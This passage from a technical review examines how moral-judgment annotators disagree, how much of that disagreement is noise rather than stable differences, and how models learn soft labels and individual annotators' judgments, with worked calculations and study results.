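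### How much of the disagreement lies within one person?

The figures that Boerstler and colleagues published for the repeated pairs allow a rough estimate of how much disagreement comes from people answering inconsistently. The researchers did not make this calculation themselves.

Take the pair in which patient A would gain 25 years of life and patient B would gain 20. A has two elderly dependents to B's one. B has waited seven years to A's five, could work 30 hours a week to A's 10, and is overweight, while A's weight is normal. Participants chose A in 63.2 percent of their answers. Two answers drawn at random from the whole pool therefore differ with probability

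$$2 \times 0.632 \times 0.368 \approx 0.465$$

Now draw both answers from the same person. If that person's stability is $s$, the answers differ with probability $2s(1-s)$. Averaging this over all participants requires the mean stability, 0.858, and its standard deviation, 0.141:

$$2\,(0.858 - 0.858^2 - 0.141^2) \approx 0.204$$

About 44 percent of the disagreement over these two patients (0.204 divided by 0.465) would arise even if one person gave both answers. The rest comes from lasting differences between people. The same calculation for other pairs in the study gives the following results.

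| Pair | Answers for the more popular patient | Two random answers differ | Two answers by one person differ | Share arising within one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contested (the pair above) | 63.2% | 0.465 | 0.204 | 44% |
| Contested | 52.9% | 0.498 | 0.194 | 39% |
| Contested | 71.9% | 0.404 | 0.171 | 42% |
| Easy | 99.2% | 0.016 | 0.017 | About all |

In the smaller study, which had 19 usable participants, one pair divided people to a similar degree, and the share there was 29 percent.

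These numbers also imply how often people would repeat a minority answer. On the pair above, people would repeat about 72 percent of their answers for patient B if they judged the pair again. If those answers were pure occasion noise, people would repeat only 37 percent of them, the rate at which they chose B overall. On the easy pair, they would repeat almost none of the minority answers. This supports treating a lone dissenting label on an easy item as a slip. It also suggests that a majority vote on a contested item mostly discards answers that people would give again.

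The estimate assumes that each person's tendency stayed fixed for two weeks, so it counts any real change of mind as inconsistency. That makes the share of disagreement within one person too high. The share may also be too low, because some participants may have remembered their earlier answers and repeated them. Someone who judged a pair only 10 or 20 times may also look more consistent than they are, because they had few chances to waver. Correcting for the limited number of presentations would raise the share from 44 percent to between 46 and 49. With only 52 people, chance could also move the figure by about ten percentage points in either direction. The researchers chose these pairs to divide opinion, and the participants were mostly Americans with no stake in the outcome, so the share could be quite different for family quarrels or political tweets.

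### When is a changed answer a change of view?

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, distinguish legitimate changes in a person's moral views from arbitrary ones. A change is legitimate if it comes from reflection, experience or a new value, as when someone thinks harder about waiting lists and decides that they matter more than working hours. It is arbitrary if it comes from something like tiredness or a lapse of attention. They argue that an AI system meant to follow people's moral views should take account of legitimate changes and ignore arbitrary ones.

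Their study used the same kind of kidney question with many more people. Of the 1,410 who took part, 404 completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks, and 132 of these completed all five. Sessions were about two days apart. Each patient had eight listed characteristics, including past violent crimes, alcohol use and the chance that the body would reject the kidney. As before, six pairs appeared twice in every session. In two of these pairs, seven characteristics favoured one patient and one favoured the other. The other four pairs balanced the considerations evenly.

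On average, participants departed from their usual answer between 6 and 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair, and more often on the balanced pairs. Their answers were again less stable when the two patients scored nearly equally by their own weights. This result is stronger than the earlier study's because Keswani and colleagues estimated the weights only from pairs that were not repeated. The earlier researchers had used all of a participant's answers, including the ones whose stability they wanted to explain.

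To look for deeper change, Keswani and colleagues then fitted a model to each session and tracked how much each characteristic counted. Models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less, which suggests that some people's priorities drifted. They also split participants at the median, both on the stability of their answers and on the stability of these models. The 147 people in the upper half on both measures changed in different ways from the 153 in the lower half on both. The group sizes are weak evidence of how common instability is, because a median split always puts about half of the participants in the less stable half.

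People who were stable on both measures came to rely more on their single most important characteristic. They may have worked out what mattered to them, which would make their later answers the better guide, or they may have grown tired and taken a shortcut, which would make their earlier answers better. People who were unstable on both measures kept using many characteristics and kept changing the weights. They may have been answering erratically or still forming a view. Keswani and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right from choices alone, even with several sessions of data, and they call for studies that also collect people's reasons.

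Neural networks each trained on one participant's choices made errors 16 percentage points more often for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. Training on more recent answers might remove those errors if the instability reflects a developing view, but if it is arbitrary, a better model cannot remove all of them.

In interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked 20 Americans to explain aloud how they decided which patient should get a kidney. Four changed an opinion during the conversation. Six said they were unsure of some judgments, and some noted that more information about a patient might change their decision. The participants also disagreed about which patient characteristics mattered and how. Ten used rules more complicated than "more is better", such as a threshold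 beyond which a characteristic began to count. Twenty people are too few to establish how common each pattern is, but the interviews do show that a changed answer can come from thinking and that people who disagree may be applying different principles.

### Asking annotators to review their own labels

Another way to separate mistakes from real differences is to show annotators their earlier reasoning and ask whether they still accept it. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) did this for language inference, a non-moral task in which annotators read a passage and decide whether, if it is true, a second statement is true, false or undetermined. Four annotators labelled 500 items on which earlier annotators had disagreed and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, which produced 1,933 explanations.

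At least a month later, the same four people read all the explanations for each item, including their own, without names attached, and judged whether each one made sense. Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label as legitimate variation if at least one annotator who had chosen it still approved their own explanation, and as an error if none did.

In one item, a passage says that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and annotators judged the statement that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator had marked the statement true and another had marked it false, but both rejected their own reasoning on a second reading. The two who had called it undetermined stood by their answer because the passage gives a low price but no maximum.

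Annotators approved 89 percent of their own explanations. The labels behind the other 11 percent counted as errors, and 188 of the 500 items had at least one. When the researchers removed these errors, Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50, so error was common, but much disagreement remained among labels that people still defended. When the researchers instead kept only explanations that at least two of the other three annotators accepted, alpha reached 0.69. That rule gives cleaner data but also discards answers that annotators stood by.

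Chew and colleagues later applied their statistical model to this dataset and found evidence for every source of variation they had proposed. So neither error nor difference of view explains all the variation, even in a task about plain factual reading.

The procedure would be harder to interpret on moral items. Annotators in the second round also saw other people's arguments, so someone who rejects an earlier label may have noticed a mistake or been persuaded. This hardly matters for language inference, because in either case the annotator now thinks the label was wrong. But someone who gives up a moral judgment after reading a good objection has changed their view, and the earlier label was still an honest record of what they thought at the time.

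### What do the lasting differences follow?

In the kidney studies, people who consistently disagreed seemed to weigh the same facts differently, but the studies don't show why. Research comparing labels with annotators' beliefs deals mainly with toxic or offensive language, and labeling such language is related to moral judgment but isn't the same task.

*Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) reports two online studies in which politically and demographically diverse participants rated the toxicity of posts and answered questions about their beliefs on matters such as free speech and race. More conservative participants, and those who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate posts in the African American English dialect as toxic. This pattern is hard to explain as occasion noise, because random slips would not make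 annotators' ratings line up with their politics. But stable judgments can still be bad, as the ratings linked to racist beliefs show.

In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) studied culture and moral values together. They asked 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight regions to rate how offensive online comments were. Each person rated 40 comments in English, and at least three people in every region rated each of the 4,554 comments. Participants also completed a version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire that divides fairness into equality and proportionality.

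Most annotators in one region sometimes chose the opposite label from most annotators in another. For example, one commenter asked whether "God's law" changes because more Americans now support adultery, abortion and same-sex marriage. The majority label was "offensive" in North America, Latin America, the Arab countries and the Indian region, and "not offensive" in Western Europe, Oceania, sub-Saharan Africa and East Asia. A company that hired annotators only in North America would have recorded a different gold label from one that hired only in Western Europe.

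Davani and colleagues sorted participants into six groups with similar answers to a moral questionnaire. They divided the agreement within each group by its members' agreement with everyone else, so a ratio above 1 means that members agreed with one another more than with outsiders. The ratio varied more across these groups than across regions, where it ranged from 1.00 in East Asia to 1.36 in sub-Saharan Africa. People who cared little about purity and moderately about everything else had the highest ratio, 1.46. Those who endorsed the questionnaire's statements least had a ratio of 0.75, so they agreed with outsiders more than with one another. The other four groups were close to 1.

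These differences are real but small. Even in the most cohesive group, agreement was only 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.12 between its members and outsiders. Agreement was low partly because the researchers chose half of the comments expecting people to disagree about them. Each participant also rated a comment only once, so an unknown part of the remaining disagreement is occasion noise. The study shows that sharing a region or a moral outlook can make people's labels somewhat more alike, but it leaves most of the disagreement unexplained.

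Features of the text explain some of the remaining disagreement. Falk and Lapesa found that they accounted for 18 percent of the variation in disagreement on the Twitter corpus. In two other datasets where annotators identify moral concerns or values, the same analysis explained less of the variation, about 10 percent for Reddit posts and 3 percent for arguments about public issues. Annotators generally disagreed more about longer texts. They also disagreed more about ironic tweets and Reddit posts, and less about texts that told a story. The researchers suggest that the arguments left less room for different readings because they were better written and came with stricter instructions.

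A language model can find much more in the text than these features capture. In *Will Annotators Disagree?*, Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict whether four annotators would disagree about the values behind an argument. They used the same collection of arguments on which Falk and Lapesa had explained only 3 percent of the disagreement. One argument was that a multi-party system would bring in fresh ideas. One annotator linked this to equal opportunity for everyone, and another to achievement and personal security. The best model had an F1 score of 0.80, compared with 0.51 for random guessing. The two studies measured disagreement differently, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but the result suggests that an argument's subject and content matter a good deal more than its length or tone.

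Disagreement that can be predicted from a text could be noise or a difference in values. A difficult text might make each reader waver, as the closely matched kidney patients did, or it might raise an issue that divides readers with settled views. Wording can also change one person's verdict. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) tested four kinds of framing effect, in which people judge a case differently depending on how it is presented. Earlier experiments had given different versions to different people, a design that they argue can't accurately measure the size of the effect. They gave the versions to the same people and concluded that framing makes some moral judgments unreliable. Two annotators who disagree about an item might therefore have agreed if the researcher had worded it differently.

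## How does a model learn the spread of moral judgments?

On contested questions, most of the answers that a majority vote discards are ones people would give again. The simplest way to keep them is to train a model on the share of annotators who gave each answer, called a soft label. If three of five annotators call an action wrong and two call it acceptable, the model is trained to predict 60 percent "wrong" and 40 percent "acceptable".

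### From votes to a training target

A classifier assigns a probability to each possible answer. During training, a loss function measures how far these probabilities are from the target, and the program adjusts the model to make the loss smaller. The most common loss is cross-entropy:

$$L = -\sum_c p_c \log q_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the target for answer $c$, and $q_c$ is the model's probability for it. A gold label, which researchers in this field often call a hard label, sets the target to 1 for the majority answer and 0 for the rest. The loss is then $-\log q$, where $q$ is the probability of "wrong", and it keeps falling as $q$ approaches 1. With the soft label, the loss on the same item is

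$$L = -0.6\log q - 0.4\log(1-q)$$

This is lowest when $q$ is exactly 0.6.

| Predicted probability of "wrong" | Loss with the gold label "wrong" | Loss with the 60/40 soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.85 |

A model that predicts 0.9 is therefore still too hesitant by the gold label and far too confident by the soft one.

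A model trained on gold labels can still learn some uncertainty, because it learns from many items at once. Suppose 60 percent of a population would call each of a thousand similar actions wrong. By the arithmetic of Condorcet's theorem, a majority of five annotators will say "wrong" about 68 percent of these actions, and a majority of 11 about 75 percent. A model that can't tell the actions apart will learn a probability of 68 or 75 percent instead of 60. Majority voting exaggerates the lead of the more popular answer, and does so more as the number of annotators per action grows.

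When several labels can apply to one text, each label needs its own soft label, the share of annotators who chose it. Ohman and Koufakou (2026), in *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation*, calculated these shares for emotions in Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. The same method would suit the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, where a tweet can express both harm and cheating. Even researchers who keep every answer have to decide whether a blank counts as one. One of Ohman and Koufakou's three annotators had marked emotions in only 184 of 1,677 sentences. If the other two mark fear and this annotator leaves a blank, the soft label for fear is 67 percent if the blank counts as a "no" and 100 percent if it counts as missing. Ohman and Koufakou treated blanks as missing because this annotator seemed not to have engaged with the task.

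### What a share of five votes leaves out

A soft label from a small panel is a rough estimate. If 60 percent of a population would call an action wrong, the share who say so in a random panel of five has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{5}} \approx 0.22$$

or 22 percentage points. Such a panel splits three to two for "wrong" only 35 percent of the time. It produces a majority for "acceptable" 32 percent of the time and a unanimous verdict 9 percent of the time. Reducing the standard error to five points would take 96 annotators per item.

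These errors partly cancel out in training, since a model that sees many similar items learns their average, but they remain a problem for anyone who wants to know how opinion divides on one particular item. They also limit test scores, because even a model that correctly predicted 60 percent for this action would miss the panel's observed share by 17 points on average.

If five annotators each answer a question once and split 60/40, the soft label also can't show whether they all waver or hold firm, opposing views. Adding more annotators would not fix this.

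Soft labels also leave out how sure people are. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) describes a post on the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" that split commenters 54 to 46, with the majority blaming the poster. Only 39 percent of the majority's comments expressed certainty, compared with 90 percent of the minority's. A soft label would record a slight lean towards blame, even though about two thirds of the comments that expressed certainty cleared the poster.

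### Scruples and the limits of prediction

The main early attempt to predict a spread of moral judgments used the same forum. Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020), in *Scruples*, collected 32,766 real-life stories and 626,714 verdicts. The verdicts are moral judgments about who behaved badly. Each one blames the author, the other person, everybody or nobody, or asks for more information. *Scruples* kept the divisive stories, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues kept only stories on which the forum nearly agreed when they built ETHICS. Models trained on *Scruples* had to predict the whole distribution of verdicts.

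In one story, the author closes the door on a salesperson before he can speak, and a friend thinks this was rude. All seven commenters blamed the salesperson. The median story has eight verdicts, so many of these distributions are as rough as the five-person panel's. Lourie and colleagues counted only direct replies to each post, which makes the verdicts more independent, although commenters can still read one another's replies.

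They also needed to know how well any model could do. Asking people to predict the distribution is difficult, so they estimated the score of an ideal predictor that knows the true shares for each story but not which people happened to comment. The method treats the verdicts on a story as random draws from its true shares:

1. Fit a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how the true shares vary from story to story, to all the verdicts.
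2. Combine it with the verdicts on one story to get a range of plausible true shares for that story.
3. Calculate the ideal predictor's cross-entropy for each possibility in that range, and average the results.
4. Repeat for every story in the test set.

In simulations that resembled the real data, the estimate was within 0.1 percent of the true value.

The best model scored 1.030, and the ideal score was 0.742 (lower is better). Ignoring the story and always predicting the forum's overall verdict frequencies would score roughly 1.13, if every verdict counted equally. The model closed only about a quarter of the gap between that baseline and the ideal. Spreading the probability evenly over the five verdicts would score 1.609, but this is a weaker baseline because 54 percent of the forum's verdicts blame the other person and 30 percent blame the author. The model was built on RoBERTa, a language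 model from 2019, and a current model would probably do better.

Models did much better on short items. Lourie and colleagues also asked crowd workers which of two actions was less ethical, for example telling a family to keep their toddler quiet in a library or putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. All five workers chose the first. The best model scored 0.566 on these pairs, where lower is better, compared with 0.693 for guessing and an ideal of 0.498. The researchers suggest that models struggled with the long stories more because the narratives were complicated than because the models lacked basic moral knowledge.

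Training on soft labels instead of gold labels improved RoBERTa's score slightly, from 1.043 to 1.027 on the stories set aside for development, which closed about 5 percent of the gap to the ideal. Treating every verdict as a separate training example gave 1.045, no better than gold labels. Some stories had thousands more verdicts than others and probably dominated the training.

Lourie and colleagues also addressed an ambiguity in the predictions. A prediction of 50 percent can mean that people are likely to split evenly, or that they are likely to agree but the model can't predict on which answer. To distinguish these cases, they had the model predict a range of possible shares. For a question with two answers, it outputs two positive numbers. If both are 1, every split is equally plausible. If both are 50, the average prediction is still an even split, but the model predicts that the true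 share will fall within about five points of it. This version also scored 1.027, matching ordinary soft labels while giving more information.

### Scoring a predicted distribution

Accuracy is a poor measure here because it depends only on the model's most likely answer. As Plank points out, a model can be highly accurate without its confidence being reasonable. Cross-entropy uses the whole distribution, but its lowest possible value depends on how much people disagree. That minimum is zero for a unanimous item and 0.67 for a 3–2 split. The loss is also infinite if the model gives zero probability to an answer that somebody chose.

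Researchers have proposed several replacements. Suppose the annotators split 60/40 and the model predicts 90/10.

| Measure | How it works | Result for this item |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan distance | Adds up the differences between the shares | 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst |
| Soft F1 | Adds up the overlap, taking the smaller share for each answer | 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, where 1 is perfect |
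| Jensen–Shannon divergence | Compares each distribution with the average of the two | About 0.09, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst |

Ratings need a different measure, because a prediction of 5 is closer to a rating of 6 than a prediction of 1 is. Wasserstein distance accounts for this by measuring how far the predicted shares would have to move along the scale to match the real ones.

Soft F1 comes from fuzzy set theory, in which something can belong to a category to a degree. *Evaluating Classification Systems Against Soft Labels with Fuzzy Precision and Recall* (2023) extended the usual measures this way and found the soft F-score more stable than choosing the best cut-off for yes-or-no answers. According to MBZUAI's *When disagreement becomes a signal for AI models* (2026), researchers there and at the University of Melbourne had lawyers compare the outputs of different training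 methods in pairs. Soft F1 did well at reproducing the lawyers' ranking, while a score based on Jensen–Shannon divergence could be misleadingly high. The 0.09 in the example looks like a close match, although the prediction misses the real share by 30 points. The lawyers' test used only one private dataset of legal questions.

Manhattan distance has its own weakness when panels are small. Suppose 90 percent of people would call an action wrong, and researchers ask three of them. All three will say "wrong" 73 percent of the time. A model that correctly predicts 90 percent will miss the observed share by about 15 points on average, while a model that predicts 100 percent will miss it by only 10. So a prediction that leaves out a small minority can score better than the correct one. Cross-entropy does not have this fault, because its expected value is lowest when the prediction equals the true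 share.

In the Learning with Disagreements shared task, teams compete to predict annotators' answers to the same test items. The 2023 competition, *SemEval-2023 Task 11*, focused on subjective tasks such as detecting offensive language. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) replaced cross-entropy with Manhattan and Wasserstein distances. Fifteen teams submitted predictions on sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and language inference, none of which are moral tasks.

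On irony, the best system had a Manhattan distance of 0.422, compared with 0.518 for a baseline that always gave the most common distribution. Its estimate of the share of annotators choosing each label was off by about 21 percentage points, instead of 26. With about five annotators per item, some of the remaining error is chance. On language inference, which used the labels and explanations that Weber-Genzel and colleagues had collected, the best score was 0.233, against 0.595 for the baseline. The three highest-ranked teams overall predicted each annotator's answer separately and then added up the results. But every annotator in the test was also in the training data, so the competition does not show how well these systems would predict the answers of new annotators.

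### Do soft labels improve on majority votes?

*Perspectives in Play* (Muscato, Passaro and colleagues, 2025) compared "multi-perspective" models, which learned from soft labels, with baselines that learned to predict the majority answer. The tasks were detecting hate speech, abusive language, irony and stance (whether a text supports or opposes a position). Some of these are related to moral judgment, but none tests it directly. The soft-label models had higher F1 scores than the baselines in seven of eight comparisons. The exception was one model on abusive language, the dataset with the least disagreement, which scored 49 with soft labels and 61 with majority labels.

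The largest gain was on hate speech, where F1 rose from about 48 to 71 or 72. However, one of the two baselines had an accuracy of 91.5 percent and an F1 of 47.8, the scores a program would get by never labeling anything hate speech, and the other did barely better. Soft labels may have helped the model detect a rare category, or the baselines may have trained badly. Accuracy hardly changed on hate speech, and on irony one soft-label model was five points less accurate than its baseline. The predicted distributions were closer to the annotators' in all eight comparisons, although this result depends on Jensen–Shannon divergence as the measure of closeness.

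Other comparisons favour simple methods. The MBZUAI and Melbourne researchers tested 14 training methods on six datasets and found that training on soft labels or individual annotations usually worked better than using their new measures as the loss. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, a 2026 study of image recognition, found that soft labels helped more on a dataset with more ambiguous images. Ohman and Koufakou, who studied emotions in Hemingway, concluded that gold labels may give the highest F1, while soft labels better reflect how much annotators vary.

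In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect judged whether the comments were sexist, a task related to moral judgment. They disagreed on 34 percent of the comments. Carelessness probably explains little of this disagreement, since the annotators gave the same label both times to 93 percent of 96 comments that they saw twice.

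Bazaid and Zubiaga trained two Arabic language models on each kind of label, gold and soft. The models predicted the majority answer almost equally well either way, with an average F1 of about 0.75. The average Manhattan distance between the predictions and the annotators' labels fell from 0.508 with gold labels to 0.486 with soft ones. This improvement was small because two larger changes partly offset each other. Soft labels brought predictions closer to the annotators on contested comments in seven of eight comparisons, but moved them further away on unanimous comments in six of eight.

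Less confident predictions would produce this pattern even if the model had not learned which comments are contested. Suppose soft labels lower its prediction from 95 to 85 percent on every comment it classifies as sexist. The Manhattan distance between the prediction and the annotators' labels then falls from 0.57 to 0.37 on comments that two of three annotators called sexist, and rises from 0.10 to 0.30 on comments that all three called sexist.

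The researchers tested whether the models could tell contested comments from unanimous ones. On a scale where 50 percent is chance and 100 is perfect, the soft-label models scored between 60 and 66, while a simple program that used only word frequencies scored 59 or 60. A model that is merely less confident about everything is little help to someone who wants to send divisive comments to a human reviewer. Homayounirad and colleagues had more success predicting disagreement about the values behind arguments, so the difficulty may depend on the task.

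### Do language models reproduce the human spread?

People now put moral questions to general-purpose language models, most of which were never trained on soft labels for those questions. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested whether these models' answers vary as people's do. They took 1,618 dilemmas posted on the same Reddit forum in the second half of 2024, with 51,776 verdicts on whether the behaviour was acceptable. To make it harder for models to rely on remembered posts, they had a language model rewrite each dilemma and kept only those it no longer recognised as coming from the forum.

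They then asked each model about each dilemma as many times as it had human verdicts, using a setting that lets answers vary between attempts. OpenAI's models missed the human share of "acceptable" verdicts by about 25 percentage points on average, and Anthropic's by 28. A panel that pooled answers from all ten models came closest, missing by 22 points. Telling a model to answer as a Reddit user of a given age and gender did not help.

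These averages are poor, because a program that answered "acceptable" half the time, whatever the dilemma, would also miss by about 25 points. It would do so because the dataset has nearly equal numbers of dilemmas at every level of agreement, from an even split to near unanimity.

The models did well when people largely agreed. On the most divisive dilemmas, the panel missed by about 30 points and OpenAI's models by 34, because even the best models often gave just one verdict, usually "acceptable". The coin-flipping program would miss by at most 10 points on these dilemmas. Russo and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may have improved.

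The models also gave a narrower range of reasons than people did. Russo and colleagues used another language model to identify the values mentioned in each explanation and sorted them into 60 groups. The ten most common values made up 82 percent of the models' mentions and 35 percent of people's. Autonomy accounted for 22 percent of the models' mentions, compared with 5.5 percent of people's.

This suggested a remedy, which the researchers call Dynamic Moral Profiling. For a dilemma about family, for example, the program looks up how often people mention each value when they discuss family dilemmas. It then draws a few values at random in those proportions and tells the model to judge with them in mind, making a new draw for each answer. The average error fell from 22 points to 8, and from 31 to 5 on the most divisive dilemmas. The researchers took the proportions from the same human explanations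 they used to study the gap, so the method might do less well in a community whose values nobody has measured.

A model's own varying answers may also understate how well it can predict people's judgments. Bazaid and Zubiaga asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra either to label a comment as sexist or not, or to predict how many of three annotators had called it sexist. Predicting the count matched the annotators more closely than labeling did, with a Manhattan distance of 0.398 instead of 0.467, and more closely than the models they had trained. But on most of the test sets, it was no better than the word-frequency program at picking out contested comments.

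Models and people can give similar moral judgments on average but differ in how much those judgments vary. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, a 2025 study, found that models ranked types of moral violation in roughly the same order as people, though they judged disloyalty less severely. Even a model that matched the human average on every question could still never express a minority view. Models may also vary too little from one case to another. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) classified the justifications that models gave for moral dilemmas and found that they were far more consistent across dilemmas than is normal for people.

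### Matching verdicts for different reasons

Even a model that reproduced the human verdicts perfectly might have reached them through different reasoning. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) asked people and language models to judge 500 items from ETHICS and give their reasons. Three annotators from a pool of five judged each item. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the majority verdict on 88 or 89 percent of items.

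In one item, someone says they don't have to pay cash at a toll booth because they stole the car. Every annotator and every model rejected this excuse, but two of the three annotators called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models called it morally wrong. The same difference appeared across the items about duties and excuses. People's most common reason was that the excuse was irrelevant (38 percent), while the three models chose "morally wrong" 57 percent of the time. The models also mentioned promise-keeping much less often than people did.

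But people's reasons also differ from one another's. When annotators could select several moral principles for everyday actions, the overlap between two people's selections averaged 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, only somewhat higher than the 0.35 between a person and a model. The three models agreed with one another much more, at 0.69. As with the verdicts, the clearest difference is that the models vary less than people do. Five annotators with similar Central European backgrounds are too few to show the full human range, which may be wider.

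*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) compared the considerations that people and models raised about the same dilemmas. Those that only people raised were more often about consequences, harm or benefit, while those that only models raised were more often about practical wisdom or how to frame the problem. Machidon and colleagues likewise found that people cited harm more often than models did for everyday actions, but models cited it more often on items about duties and excuses.

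Different reasons can lead to different verdicts when the facts change. If the driver at the toll booth had borrowed the car, someone who thought the original excuse irrelevant would also reject the new one, but someone who objected only to the theft might not. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) tested this kind of change with four older models, including GPT-4o-mini. The models' ratings matched people's on 30 familiar scenarios, but matched less closely when small changes in wording altered the meaning. People thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightly convicted prisoners than for wrongly convicted ones, while the models rated both about the same.

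## How does a model learn the judgments of individual annotators?

A soft label may record that two of five annotators called an action acceptable, but not which two. If the same two people also dissent on similar actions, knowing who they are would help predict their next answers. An annotator model takes a new item and an annotator's identity and predicts how that person would label the item.

Most annotator models have two parts. The first is a text encoder shared by all annotators, usually an existing language model, which turns each item into a list of several hundred numbers. The second is a separate set of numbers for each annotator, which determines how the encoder's output becomes that person's answer. During training, the encoder learns from everyone's labels, while each annotator's numbers depend mainly on that annotator's own labels.

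### A separate output layer for each annotator

In an early version of this design, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues added a separate output layer, called a head, for each annotator to BERT, a language model from 2018. Their main test used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen annotators had judged whether posts were hate speech, a task related to moral judgment, and labelled about 4,800 posts each on average.

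The researchers also tried the more obvious approach of training a whole model for each annotator. This took 158 minutes instead of 22 and predicted individual labels slightly less well, with an F1 of 60.9 out of 100 instead of 63.2. Each model learned from only one person's labels, while the heads shared an encoder trained on everyone's.

The heads also predicted the majority vote better, with the majority of their predictions reaching an F1 of 59.5, compared with 57.3 for a model trained on majority votes. This may be because voting can make labels inconsistent. For example, if two posts contain the same insult and different groups of three annotators judge them, one group may vote "hate speech" and the other "not hate speech", even though every annotator applied a consistent standard. A model trained on the votes is then trained on contradictory labels, while a model with separate heads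 can learn each annotator's standard.

These scores don't show how much the heads improved predictions of individual labels, because the researchers did not test the majority-trained model on those labels. The heads' predictions did vary more on posts that people disagreed about, and this variation tracked disagreement better than the usual measures of a model's confidence.

Heads work badly for annotators who have labelled few examples. In a second test, 82 annotators had marked emotions in Reddit posts, which is not a moral task. Fear appeared in 1.6 percent of an average annotator's labels, so someone with 100 labels would have marked it once or twice. Some heads had no positive examples. The heads beat the majority-trained model on two of six emotions, and on four of six after the researchers removed everyone with fewer than 1,000 labels. The differences were mostly small compared with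 the variation between training runs.

### Two models of 23 annotators' moral labels

Ren and colleagues applied annotator modelling to the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, where annotators mark the moral concerns that a tweet expresses. They trained a separate model for each of the five foundations. The care model, for example, predicts whether a particular annotator would mark a tweet as care, harm or neither ("absent"). The researchers compared two ways of representing the annotators.

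In the simpler one, the bias-only variant, the model first computes three scores for the tweet that are the same for everyone. It then adds three numbers that belong to the annotator:

$$s_{ij} = W h_i + b + B_j$$

Here $h_i$ is BERT's list of 768 numbers for tweet $i$, $W$ and $b$ turn it into the shared scores, and $B_j$ is annotator $j$'s bias towards or against each answer. The softmax function converts the resulting scores into probabilities. A penalty during training keeps the average bias near zero. The invented numbers below show the effect on one tweet.

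| | Care | Harm | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared scores | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Probabilities for an annotator with no bias | 24% | 9% | 67% |
| Another annotator's bias | +0.8 | 0.0 | −0.8 |
| Probabilities for that annotator | 58% | 10% | 32% |

The model predicts "absent" for the first annotator and "care" for the second. But the second annotator's bias multiplies the odds of "care" over "absent" by about five for every tweet. The bias-only variant can therefore represent how readily each annotator uses a label, but not that they apply it to different kinds of tweets. Suppose one annotator sees harm mainly when police officers get hurt, and another mainly when protesters do. If both use the label equally often, their biases may be identical.

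The linear variant can represent that difference. It reduces the tweet to 256 numbers, $z_i$, and gives each annotator a separate set of weights for them:

$$s_{ij} = W_j z_i + b_j$$

Each annotator now has 771 numbers per foundation instead of three. If some of the 256 numbers reflect whether a tweet is about the police, the model can learn that two annotators respond to that content in opposite ways.

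The researchers tested both variants on new tweets labeled by the same 23 annotators, along with a baseline model trained on the same individual labels without information about who gave them. They scored all three models by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for virtue, vice and absent, which counts rare labels as much as common ones.

| Foundation | Baseline | Bias-only | Linear | Gain from baseline to linear |
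|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 57.3 | 64.6 | 71.3 | 14.0 |
| Care | 67.4 | 70.2 | 75.1 | 7.7 |
| Fairness | 69.7 | 71.1 | 74.9 | 5.2 |
| Loyalty | 62.1 | 64.3 | 70.0 | 7.9 |
| Purity | 56.3 | 62.7 | 72.9 | 16.6 |
| Overall | 62.6 | 66.8 | 72.8 | 10.2 |

A gain of ten points is large, even over a baseline that predicts the same answer for every annotator of a tweet and so must be wrong about at least one of them whenever they disagree.

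Ren and colleagues emphasise that the gains were larger for authority, loyalty and purity than for care and fairness. Psychologists call the first three "binding" foundations, and fewer people endorse them. Ren and colleagues interpret both the larger gains and the lower agreement on these three as signs of greater ambiguity. However, loyalty gained hardly more than care, so authority and purity account for almost all of the difference. Across the five foundations, the lower the baseline score, the larger the gain. Authority and purity may therefore have gained more partly because they had more room to improve.

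To predict each tweet's gold label, the researchers averaged the model's predictions for all 23 annotators. The bias-only variant did about as well as a model trained directly on the gold labels, but the linear variant did much worse. Part of the reason may be that a gold label usually reflects the three or four people who judged the tweet, not all 23. Another possible reason, suggested by Ren and colleagues, is that the model had to predict how annotators would label tweets on topics they had never worked on.

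### Moral outlook, labelling habits or topics?

Ren and colleagues conclude that disagreement in this corpus is "a learnable feature instead of annotation noise". The results rule out that annotators differ only through random slips, since nobody could predict those from an annotator's identity. But an annotator's labels could be predictable for reasons other than their moral outlook.

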